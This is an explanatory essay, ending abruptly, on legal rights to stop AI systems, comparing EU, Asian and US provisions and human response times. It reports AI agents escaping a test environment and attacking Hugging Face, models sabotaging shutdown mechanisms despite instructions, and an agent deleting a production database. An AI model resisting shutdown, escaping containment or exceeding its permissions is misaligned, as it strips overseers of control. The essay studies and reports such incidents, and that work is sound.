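# Legal rights to stop AI systems and the time people need to use them

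## What a right to stop consists of, and what a person must do to use it

A right to stop is any legal provision under which someone can, may or must interrupt a running system. Britain and the United States wrote such provisions for railways in the nineteenth century, and legislators have since added others for workplaces, chemical plants, aircraft and, in the last few years, artificial intelligence. These provisions protect people only if someone can intervene before the harm occurs. Researchers on automated driving have spent about twenty years measuring how long a driver who has left the steering to a computer needs to notice a hazard, work out what is happening and act.

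The question has become more pressing as AI systems have moved from producing text to taking actions. A chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if someone relies on it, but a program with access to a bank account, a file system or a motor can do harm directly. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study still in preprint, points out that a command to stop such a system may come too late to prevent harm even if it is delayed by only seconds.

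### Four legal forms

Legislators and commentators use much the same words for four different things.

A stop capability is a button, switch or command that makes a machine halt. Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act (consolidated text, European Commission's *Article 14* page) requires one for high-risk systems, "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Authority is permission to use the capability. Everyone present at an escalator has this authority. In a Californian oil refinery, any employee may recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

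A duty to stop, unlike a right, leaves a person no choice. The 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway required drivers to stop the train if they ran over a detonator, a small explosive charge that railway staff clipped to the rail as a warning, even if they could see no reason to stop. A public authority's power to order a stop belongs to officials who may be far from the machine. The US Federal Aviation Administration used such a power in March 2019, when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of the type's second fatal crash.

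Any of these can exist without the others. Perez imagines an AI agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account. A command would switch the oven off, but the child has no permission to give it. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger may warn the employer and the workers but cannot close the plant. The Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order.

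Perez also tried to establish which element is usually missing. Two language models from rival laboratories coded some 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, and Perez settled by hand their disagreements over physical harm and autonomous systems. Of the 1,213 incidents that survived screening, 972 involved no stop. In 340 of those, a stop was available and nobody used it. The other 632 lacked either the legal authority for a stop (506 cases) or the technology (126). This split depends on the coding rules, which treated deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap rather than a technical one. For physical harm, by contrast, 51 of 64 cases lacked the technology. Those numbers are small, and 18 of the 51 cases concern chatbots whose conversations led to injury, but they suggest that where a machine can hurt someone directly, people more often lack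 the technology to stop it than the legal authority.

The legal forms also operate at different speeds. A regulator that grounds a fleet within days can prevent later crashes but can hardly stop one already under way. Stopping a crash in progress depends on whether the person at the controls has both the capability and the authority to intervene, and uses them in time.

### Intervening and stopping altogether

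Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes an intervention, which temporarily pauses or corrects an automated process and then lets it resume, from an emergency stop, which ends the process and requires a restart. For example, a driver whose car is parking itself can pause it until a group of small children has passed, or take the wheel and finish parking. In trucks, the automatic brake sometimes reacts to cars joining from a slip road, so some drivers switch it off there and occasionally forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the brake for a set time and then restores it.

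The EU provision covers both kinds of action and sets no time limit for either, but the choice between them affects how long a person takes. Herrmann observes that people tend to avoid the emergency stop and let the process run, because stopping can mean a costly interruption and a slow restart. A less costly pause with a quick restart might therefore be used sooner. More refined interventions tend to take longer because they require more thought. Herrmann ranks interventions on six levels of mental effort, from a simple pause up to adjusting several processes that affect one another. He based the ranking on a theory of how people plan their actions and has not tested it on users.

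Taking over a moving car belongs to the second of those levels. The car is still moving at full speed, and the driver must steer it properly from the first moment, so understanding the situation matters more than it does when stopping an escalator.

### From noticing to a safe state

To stop a running system, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to act, and act. They must then wait for the system to reach a safe state, in which it no longer adds to the danger. Accidents that Perez collects show how a stop can fail at different points in this process.

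In Glasgow in 2004, gas leaked from a corroded underground pipe into a basement that had no gas detector, so no alarm warned anyone before the explosion. At DuPont's La Porte chemical plant in Texas in 2014, alarms began to signal high pressure at 2:51 in the morning, but the operators attributed the pressure to a familiar problem with condensed water in the pipes. The real cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

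People can also understand the danger and still not use the stop control. On 27 February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and two pulled at him briefly. The stop button was marked and within reach, and anyone may press it, but nobody did until a transit employee arrived. The man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding passengers to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes, though one case cannot prove that the campaign made the difference.

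To stop a system, a person may only have to press a button, or they may have to get their hands and feet back to a steering wheel and pedals. How long the machine then takes to stop depends on the machine. A train keeps moving for its full braking distance. Operators must shut down a chemical plant in a fixed order, because an abrupt halt can cause the chemical release they are trying to prevent.

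A stopped system can still be dangerous. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying crude oil for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, with too few hand brakes applied to hold it without the air brakes. After a fire in the lead locomotive, firefighters followed railway instructions and shut the engine down, which cut off the air supply to the brakes. The pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and forty-seven people died.

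These stages give a test. A stop prevents the harm only if the times they take add up to no more than the time budget, which is the time from the warning or first visible sign of a hazard until harm can no longer be avoided:

notice + understand + decide + act + reach a safe state ≤ time budget

The budget runs until the moment when the system would do the damage if it were still operating, rather than until the last moment when pressing the button would help. This is because the left side already includes the wait for a safe state.

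In an invented example, a company lets a program pay its suppliers. The program displays each payment and sends the money after a fixed delay unless a clerk cancels. When a payment is about to go to a fraudster's account, the clerk takes 5 seconds to notice it, 20 to see that the account number is wrong, 10 to decide and 5 to find and press the button. The bank then needs 10 seconds to process the cancellation, during which the payment can still leave. Stopping the payment therefore takes 50 seconds. A 90-second delay leaves 40 seconds to spare. If the delay is 45 seconds, the clerk presses the button after 40, but the money still goes because the bank hasn't finished processing the cancellation. Timing only the clerk would wrongly suggest that 45 seconds is enough.

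This arithmetic needs a correction for vehicles, because a braking car covers less ground each second than one that holds its speed. Under steady braking, a car that takes four seconds to stop travels only as far as it would have in two seconds at its initial speed. If the time budget assumes that the car holds its initial speed, the stop therefore counts as two seconds. A stop that fails the test may still be worth making, because braking reduces the speed of the collision.

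The stages also overlap. A driver may reach for the wheel while still working out what is lying in the road. The total should include only the time that each stage adds, which can be much less than its full length.

Most published measurements cover only part of the total time a person needs to intervene. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments in which drivers resumed control from a computer. Takeover time was counted from the warning or critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button, and it averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 results. Many experimenters stop timing when the driver has turned the wheel two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way, and by then the car has barely begun to respond. Drivers can also brake hard without having looked in the mirror, so they may not yet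 have regained situation awareness, meaning a grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their figures measure how quickly drivers took over, not how well. They note that in some experiments, drivers with little time or a heavy mental load reacted fast but dangerously, braking or steering violently. They also acknowledge that the averages are too low because they exclude drivers who never reacted. A successful stop therefore requires a takeover time shorter than the time budget, but meeting that requirement doesn't show that the driver did the right thing or that the car then had room to respond.

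### Who has to notice, and what happens if nobody acts

On the scale of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering standards body, the level determines whether the driver or the system must watch for hazards. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to intervene immediately, possibly without a warning. The time budget starts when the hazard first becomes visible, even if the driver isn't looking. At Level 3, the system monitors the road, so the driver may read or watch a film but must respond to a takeover request, a signal to resume control. The time budget then starts with the request, which makes noticing easier. Understanding the situation may well be harder, because a driver who has been reading has to build up a picture of the traffic from nothing.

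Outside driving, people more often speak of a person in the loop, whose approval the system needs before it acts, or on the loop, who can stop the system but doesn't have to approve what it does. Usage is not settled. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, whom Perez quotes, count anyone who can intervene in an individual decision as "in" the loop, which would include both.

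The narrower meanings are useful because they determine what happens when a person does not respond. The clerk in the example was on the loop, so the payment was lost if the clerk was too slow to cancel it. If the company had set the program to wait for approval, the clerk could have spent five minutes checking the account number, and the only harm would have been the delay. The veto window is the time in which a person on the loop can still cancel an action. In the example, the program waited 45 seconds, but the veto window was only 35 seconds because a cancellation needed ten seconds to take effect. Requiring approval in advance does not help when waiting is dangerous. A car approaching an obstacle cannot pause while its driver decides what to do, and a Level 2 driver is on the loop for the whole trip.

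People disagree about the value of a right to stop. Some hold that it protects people because it requires manufacturers to build in a control and puts somebody in a position to use it when other safeguards fail. In the text that the European Commission publishes, the aim of human oversight is to prevent or minimise such risks. Others call the right empty wherever people cannot do what it requires, as Ben Green did after studying forty-one oversight policies, and warn that it shifts blame to whoever was closest to the stop button. A third group, including Perez for some systems, would have the machine stop itself first and then call a person.

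## What the laws on stopping AI provide

Few laws on AI require anyone to stop a system, and none of them sets a response time for the person operating it. Perez surveyed forty instruments, including statutes, international codes, technical standards and company policies, and found a binding stop provision in seven. These are the EU AI Act, two Korean framework acts, two Chinese sets of measures, Vietnam's AI law and a Californian statute on labelling AI-generated content. Only the EU Act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system while it is running. The other four provide for stopping a service or someone's use of it. For example, a regulator may suspend a chatbot service, or a company may have to revoke a customer's licence.

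That difference matters more for some systems than for others. When a company suspends a chatbot service, the conversations end and little else keeps running. An AI agent, which carries out tasks by operating other software, may already have issued instructions that other computers keep executing after the company suspends it.

The count also depends on Perez's rules. He included enacted laws that do not apply yet, and he counted Korea's newer act although its minister can only order a company to end a violation. He left out laws, such as vehicle codes, that govern older activities in which AI now plays a part. The seven do not include, for example, a Texas law that requires the state to suspend or restrict an automated vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle is not in safe operational condition.

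The other thirty-three instruments contain no stop provision or only a non-binding one. Several AI companies have promised to delay developing or releasing a model that proves too dangerous, but these promises don't cover models already in use. One non-binding document, Microsoft's internal standard of 2022, tells developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn off a feature, and how long each step takes to reach every endpoint. This covers only the time the system takes, not the time a person needs.

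### The European Union's stop button

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, the company that puts it on the market under its own name, to supply it in a form that people can oversee. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment and policing, and AI in the safety parts of some products. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, assigns the people who oversee it. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system produces. They must also have a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state, a term the Act does not define. The European Commission's consolidated text shows that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, did not change the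 wording of the stop clause.

The provider must enable each of these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Under Article 14(3), oversight must also suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider may build in the oversight measures where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. These clauses give a provider some room to omit a stop button. For example, the provider of a program that ranks job applicants could argue that it doesn't need one, because the program does nothing until somebody reads the ranking, and a recruiter who distrusts the ranking can ignore it. The argument is much weaker for a system that acts without waiting for a person, since oversight must suit the system's autonomy. But the provider makes that judgement first, and an authority might not examine it until something has gone wrong.

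Article 14 does not specify when the overseer should use the stop button. Recital 73, part of the preamble that guides courts in interpreting the Act, describes an overseer who can decide "if, when and how" to intervene. The overseer therefore has wide discretion and no duty under Article 14 to act. The recital also calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override.

Article 14 requires human confirmation of a system's output in only one case, remote biometric identification, which is the recognition of people at a distance. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

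Article 14 sets no response time, but its first paragraph requires that people can oversee the system "effectively" while it is in use. A lawyer could argue that a stop button fails this standard if nobody could press it before the harm is done. The provider must also assess the oversight measures in its technical documentation and describe them in the instructions for use. Either document would be a natural place to compare the time budget with the time an overseer needs, but the Act does not require this comparison.

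Article 26(5) turns the choice to stop a system into a duty, but for the organisation that deploys it rather than the individual overseer. A deployer must suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to consider that using the system according to the instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also, "without undue delay", inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. It is less clear whether that phrase also applies to the suspension, but a deployer that reported a danger and kept the system running would have a hard time defending itself.

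A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must "immediately" correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. A firm that puts its own name on another company's high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, legally becomes the provider. The original company then owes the new provider only cooperation, information and reasonable technical access, even though it may still be running the underlying model. As Perez points out, this can shift the duty to act to the party less able to carry it out.

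Public authorities act later and more slowly. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a system in breach and dangerous must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator does not, the authority must itself restrict or withdraw the system. Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous, and Article 83 covers persistent formal faults such as a missing CE marking, the label that declares conformity with EU rules. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system already in use, so these powers apply to running systems, but no authority may operate the stop button that Article 14 requires.

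Under Article 93(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, the kind that underlies chatbots and many other products. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to withdraw a model, if necessary, when its systemic risks are unacceptable, but each company decides for itself whether they are.

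All the fixed periods in these provisions are measured in days. Even the deadline for reporting a serious incident is generally 15 days, or 10 if someone has died and 2 for the most serious categories.

The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Until then, a provider that sells a high-risk system without a stop button does not breach Article 14, although other laws, such as those on machinery, may still require one. Under the original Act, Articles 82 and 83 were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

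### Korea, Vietnam and China

Since 2020, Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has let the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown of an AI system or service to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The request can go to a company that developed the technology, provides the service or uses it. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to, but the article sets no deadline.

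The law also doesn't ensure that a shutdown would work. The Minister of Science and ICT may publish the details of an emergency shutdown and recommend that companies adopt it, but companies don't have to build one. A company could therefore receive a lawful request that it has no technical means to carry out, and might well argue that this is good cause for not complying. Perez doubts that the power could meet a real emergency, because the law spreads it across the whole central government without putting any one body in charge.

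Under Korea's Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, the minister may order a company to stop or correct a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. The act mentions emergency shutdown once, in a clause that funds research into how to implement it.

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities more clearly. Under Article 12, when a serious incident occurs, developers and providers must "promptly" fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Organisations that deploy the system, and its users, must record and report the incident and help to resolve it. State agencies may require a suspension, recall or reassessment when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail first. Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibility in any national law he surveyed. However, because these duties begin only when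 a serious incident occurs, some harm will usually have happened before Article 12 requires anyone to act.

Under a transitional rule, systems that were running before the law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the authority may have a system suspended or shut down if it poses a risk of serious harm, even if nothing has gone wrong. The authority can therefore intervene earlier against these systems than it can against new ones under Article 12.

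The Chinese provisions apply to services and are mainly intended to control information. Since 2023, a company that discovers illegal content from its generative AI must promptly stop producing and transmitting it. Regulators may suspend the service if the company refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. The rules on human-like chatbots that took effect on 15 July 2026 also address safety by requiring a company that discovers a major security threat in its service to limit the functions or stop the service, and to keep the relevant records. These rules also give users a limited right to stop the service, which must end promptly when a user asks to leave a conversation. Perez does not count this right because the system keeps running for everyone else.

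### The United States: a stop without a law on stopping AI

A government order can lead a company to withdraw an AI product even without a shutdown law. On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to act.

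The government used an export control, citing a method of bypassing the model's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, then trained a filter against it and restored access to Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July. A government order can therefore stop a model within hours, at least when one company runs it on servers it controls. Such an order can also affect people it does not cover. Every American user lost access to Fable 5, although the government had barred only foreigners from using it.

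No federal statute on AI gives an official the power to stop a running system. State laws mostly require disclosure and reporting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for example, require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents but give nobody the power to interrupt the model. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, but none of the laws requires a company to end a conversation with a user in distress.

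Among the American instruments in Perez's survey, only California's AI Transparency Act contains a binding stop, which protects the hidden disclosure that marks content as AI-generated. A company that discovers that a licensee has disabled this disclosure must revoke the licence within 96 hours, the shortest fixed deadline for a stop in any of the seven binding instruments.

California came close to a general shutdown law in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown" of a model in training, the finished model and every derivative under the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed the same capability. Developers would have had to set out in advance when they would carry out a shutdown, and to weigh the risk that it might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the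 bill on 29 September 2024. A later Californian proposal, the PAUSE Act, also did not become law. It would have stopped a companion chatbot from replying once a user had expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours. The chatbot could have resumed only after a human moderator reviewed the second message.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal is a bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. The details here come from the sponsor's copy of the text, dated 13 July.

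The bill would apply to AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company would have to operate such a system, or a product containing one, offer it to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A model that a company uses only in-house would fall outside these definitions, though the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update them every year. Companies within the thresholds would need the technical ability to do four things:

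- stop the model from producing output
- end all users' access
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the system down

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that Homeland Security would get no direct access to the developer's servers. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would check compliance by audit or inspection.

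Under the bill, the Secretary could order an AI system shut down only after determining that a covered incident has occurred. This is narrower than the power described in the sponsors' summary, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), which says the Secretary could order the shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The other kinds require no victims and include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system and the pursuit of a goal that the developer did not intend. The Secretary could therefore act before anyone is hurt, but only if the system is already misbehaving.

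The bill doesn't count incidents that happen during structured testing. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies because this was a test. Homeland Security could answer that the bill's definition of red-teaming, one form of structured testing, assumes a controlled environment, which the agents had left.

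The bill sets precise time limits for reporting incidents and challenging orders, but not for the stop itself. A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. After an order, it would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the request would not suspend the order. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and no reply would count as a refusal. The company could also ask a federal appeals court for review within 60 days. It would have to confirm that it had complied "as soon as practicable". Fines could reach $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions and $2 million a day for other violations.

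The government would play little part in a fast incident, because officials might not hear of it for two weeks and would then have to consult one another. The company could use the technical capability sooner, because it would not have to wait for an order. Perez reports that by early October the bill was with the House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection and had no cosponsor besides Moran.

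### Other bills, and California's second attempt

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, has proposed a simpler rule, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the company decide when to use it. As A News reported in *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he asked the Senate on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that one objection can defeat. Senator Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because another study would mean more delay. Paul's concern that the bill is too broad applies less to the AI Kill Switch Act, whose revenue threshold exempts all but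 the largest businesses.

The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce act earlier, while a company is still developing a model. The Secretary could suspend or restrict development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power would depend on a risk of future harm, unlike the one in the AI Kill Switch Act.

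Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler are concerned that organisations may not know which AI agents are running on their networks. Their Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, develop ways to find, monitor and shut down agents. IANS reported the bill's introduction on 21 September in *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). Such a standard would mainly help organisations notice the agents on their networks.

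California Governor Gavin Newsom is reconsidering a mandatory kill switch, an idea he once vetoed. On 18 September he ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order itself does not require a kill switch. The agencies had until 16 November to assess whether a mandatory switch was technically feasible and would be effective, with independent experts verifying it on an ongoing basis, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). None of the federal bills described here is known to include continuous outside testing of this kind. Without it, a company might discover only in an emergency that its switch does not work.

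In September, Newsom raised the possibility of calling a special session on AI, and on 18 November he released a wide-ranging set of recommendations. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (CalMatters, 2026) reported that he was promoting a kill switch to stop dangerous releases. The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature enacts them.

### What the provisions leave open

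Stopping an agent may require action in more than one place. Perez lists six: the model, the agent's connections to other software, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Different companies often control them. No instrument in force covers the servers, the processors or the power supply, and none provides for stopping an agent in several places at once. The EU Act sets the order in which companies must inform one another, but not the order in which they must act, and no company has to confirm that the system has stopped.

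Neither the EU stop clause nor Korea's Article 60 sets conditions for restarting a system, so neither helps reduce people's reluctance to use an emergency stop.

| Provision and latest reported status | Who may or must stop what | Trigger | Time limit | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Art. 14(4)(e); applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Overseer may interrupt a high-risk system | None | None | The system halts in a safe state |
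| EU AI Act, Art. 26(5); same dates | Deployer must suspend its use | Reason to consider that the system may present a risk | "Without undue delay", at least for the notice | Deployer informs provider or distributor, and authority |
| EU AI Act, Arts. 79–83; original date for Arts. 82 and 83 August 2026 | National authority may have a system corrected, withdrawn or recalled | Risk or formal fault | At most 15 working days under Art. 79 | Under Art. 79, authority acts if the operator does not |
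| EU AI Act, Art. 93(1)(c); enacted | Commission may request restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | None in the clause | None in the clause | Fine for refusal |
| Korea, Informatization Act, Art. 60; in force | Any central agency head may request a shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body | None | Recipient complies unless it has good cause |
| Korea, AI Framework Act, Art. 40(3); in force | Minister may order a company to end a violation | Breach found by investigation | None | Fine for disobeying |
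| Vietnam, AI law, Art. 12; in force | Developer and provider must fix, suspend or recall; state may require suspension | Serious incident | "Promptly" for companies | Companies notify the authority |
| China, 2023 measures; in force | Company must stop illegal content; regulator may suspend the service | Illegal content; refusal to correct or a serious case | "Promptly" for content | Company corrects the model and reports |
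| China, 2026 chatbot measures; in force | Company must limit or stop the service; regulator may order a stop | Major security threat; refusal to correct or a serious case | None for the threat | Company keeps records |
| California AI Transparency Act; in force | Company must revoke a licence | Licensee disabled the AI disclosure | 96 hours | Licensee stops using the system |
| California SB 1047; vetoed 2024 | Developer must be able to shut down fully | Conditions set by the developer | "Promptly" | Developer weighs harm to infrastructure |
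| AI Kill Switch Act; House subcommittee, October 2026 | Homeland Security may order a company to restrict or stop a system | Covered incident has occurred | None for the stop | Company preserves weights, notifies users, confirms |
| AI Emergency Button Act; fast-track blocked, September 2026 | Company holds the switch | System becomes uncontrollable, in Kennedy's account | Not reported | Not reported |
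| Frontier Act; introduced July 2026 | Commerce Secretary may suspend or restrict development | Imminent catastrophic risk | Not reported | Penalties for disobeying |
| Stop Rogue AI Act; introduced September 2026 | Standards body develops ways to shut down agents | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| California executive order; recommendations released November 2026 | Nobody yet | None yet | None yet | Legislature would have to act |

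## The view that a legal right to stop protects people

Almost none of the provisions above limits how long a stop may take. Their defenders accept this because they see the right to stop as a last safeguard for when testing and careful design have failed. The legal scholar Melanie Fink, whom Perez cites, reads Article 14 of the EU AI Act this way, with the human overseer as a "fail safe".

American supporters compare AI to ordinary machines. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) points out that factories, subways and jet skis have kill switches, and that regulators recall contaminated food and defective cars. He sees no reason to exempt AI. He wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before the current term ends in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Scholars such as Perez add that governments already stop AI systems,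 but without proper rules. Together, the supporters make four arguments.

### Many harms take hours or months

Many of the harms that people attribute to AI build up far more slowly than a car crash, which a driver may have seconds to avoid. For years, American courts used COMPAS in bail and sentencing decisions to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, while critics documented the program's inaccuracy and racial skew. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges go on using it at sentencing, with some cautions. There were years in which to suspend COMPAS, but in Perez's account, the courts that heard the challenges didn't halt it, and no institution existed to review or withdraw it.

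Even autonomous agents can take days to do their damage. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July operated on the internet unchecked for four days, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). Four days gives people plenty of time to discuss the problem and act, provided they know what is happening. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were, so it could not have told an official which company should receive a shutdown order.

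Agents may also give some warning. Perez cites an experiment by Aditya Dhodapkar and Farhaan Pishori in which a monitoring program caught about 95% of an agent's violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. But an agent can take several steps in the time a person needs to read an alert.

Some harms leave no such margin. Lieu himself mentions an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April. Such a deletion could finish long before a government department had consulted anyone. Perez accepts that courts and agencies cope badly with catastrophes that unfold too quickly for them to gather evidence, and he thinks the same is true of small harms that someone has to interrupt before they add up.

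### A late stop can still limit the damage

A harm that accumulates has no single deadline. Suppose that a benefits agency's program sends out 200 false debt notices a day and would run for 100 days if nobody intervened. An official who stops it on day 60 is too late for 12,000 people but spares another 8,000. More generally, if harm arrives at a steady rate *r* and would otherwise continue until time *T*, a stop that takes effect at time *t* prevents:

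harm prevented = *r* × (*T* − *t*)

Another 200 people receive a false notice each day the stop is delayed, but there is no single day after which stopping becomes worthless. Under the test set out earlier, each recipient has a separate time budget.

The UK Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *PJS v. News Group Newspapers*. It kept an injunction in force although the story had already appeared abroad and online, because further publication could cause more intrusion and distress. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove a nonconsensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. Many people may see the image in that time, but removing it still protects the victim from later viewers.

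The argument fails for a single irreversible harm. Uber suspended its tests of self-driving cars in 2018 after one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The suspension could protect other pedestrians but could not undo that death.

### A legal requirement gets the stop built

People can use a control only if someone has installed it. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, nothing currently requires the developers of the most powerful models to maintain a working way to intervene. Congress responded to a comparable gap in 1893 by requiring interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes, which act along the train, so that the engineer could control its speed.

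Without a requirement, outsiders often can't tell whether an AI system has a stop feature. Leon Staufer and colleagues reviewed thirty AI agents on the market, and Perez reports that most of the developers disclosed no internal safety testing and almost nothing about stop features. These features may still exist, but customers have no way to check.

The argument is weaker for models that a company runs on its own servers. In June, Anthropic withdrew its two models within hours, although no law had required it to build that capability. A legal requirement could do more for physical machines. In 2016, a security robot at a California shopping mall hit a small child and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. Perez classes this as a technical gap, because the robot had no real-time hazard detection to stop it.

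Legislators can also require only what engineers know how to build. In experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Perez describes, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. These tests were artificial and do not show how often models do this in ordinary use. Perez concludes that a stop must use controls the model cannot alter, such as the power to revoke its passwords or cut its connection to other software.

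### Clear authority removes hesitation

Lieu wants the federal government to have "clear authority and process" before an emergency begins. He argues that in June officials had to improvise with a trade law that set no risk thresholds and allowed nothing between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, criticised the resulting order in Lawfare as "standardless" and dependent on contested technical facts. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), his broader complaint is that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for using it.

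Anthropic disputed the order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts.

The June episode is evidence that officials need rules to make their decisions predictable and fair. It does not show that unclear authority makes them slow, since they acted three days after the public release. COMPAS is a better example of hesitation, because several courts could see the problem and none took responsibility for ending it. Authority does not guarantee action either, as when riders at Davis station did not press the escalator button.

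Clear rules would also settle whose orders a system should refuse. Natalie Shapira and colleagues, whom Perez cites, documented an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. An identity check would have prevented this, but checks take time, which in an emergency leaves less time to stop the system.

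Supporters disagree on who should have the authority. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that Senator Kennedy, unlike Lieu, does not want any government in charge of the switch.

### What the incident record shows

In Perez's coding of the AI Incident Database, nothing stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained. A stop was possible but absent in 632 incidents, and he coded legal authority as the missing element in 506 of them.

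The 241 stops that did occur also give the view some support. Agencies ordered 58 of them and courts 41. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, as Microsoft did within a day when its chatbot Tay began to produce racist messages in 2016. Platforms and other infrastructure providers cut off 34 systems, and built-in technical cut-offs stopped 32. Organisations thus stopped far more systems than technical cut-offs did, though agencies and courts ordered fewer than half of the stops.

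The result reverses for the systems most likely to need a quick stop. The table divides the same 632 incidents in two ways, by type of harm and by how independently the system acted.

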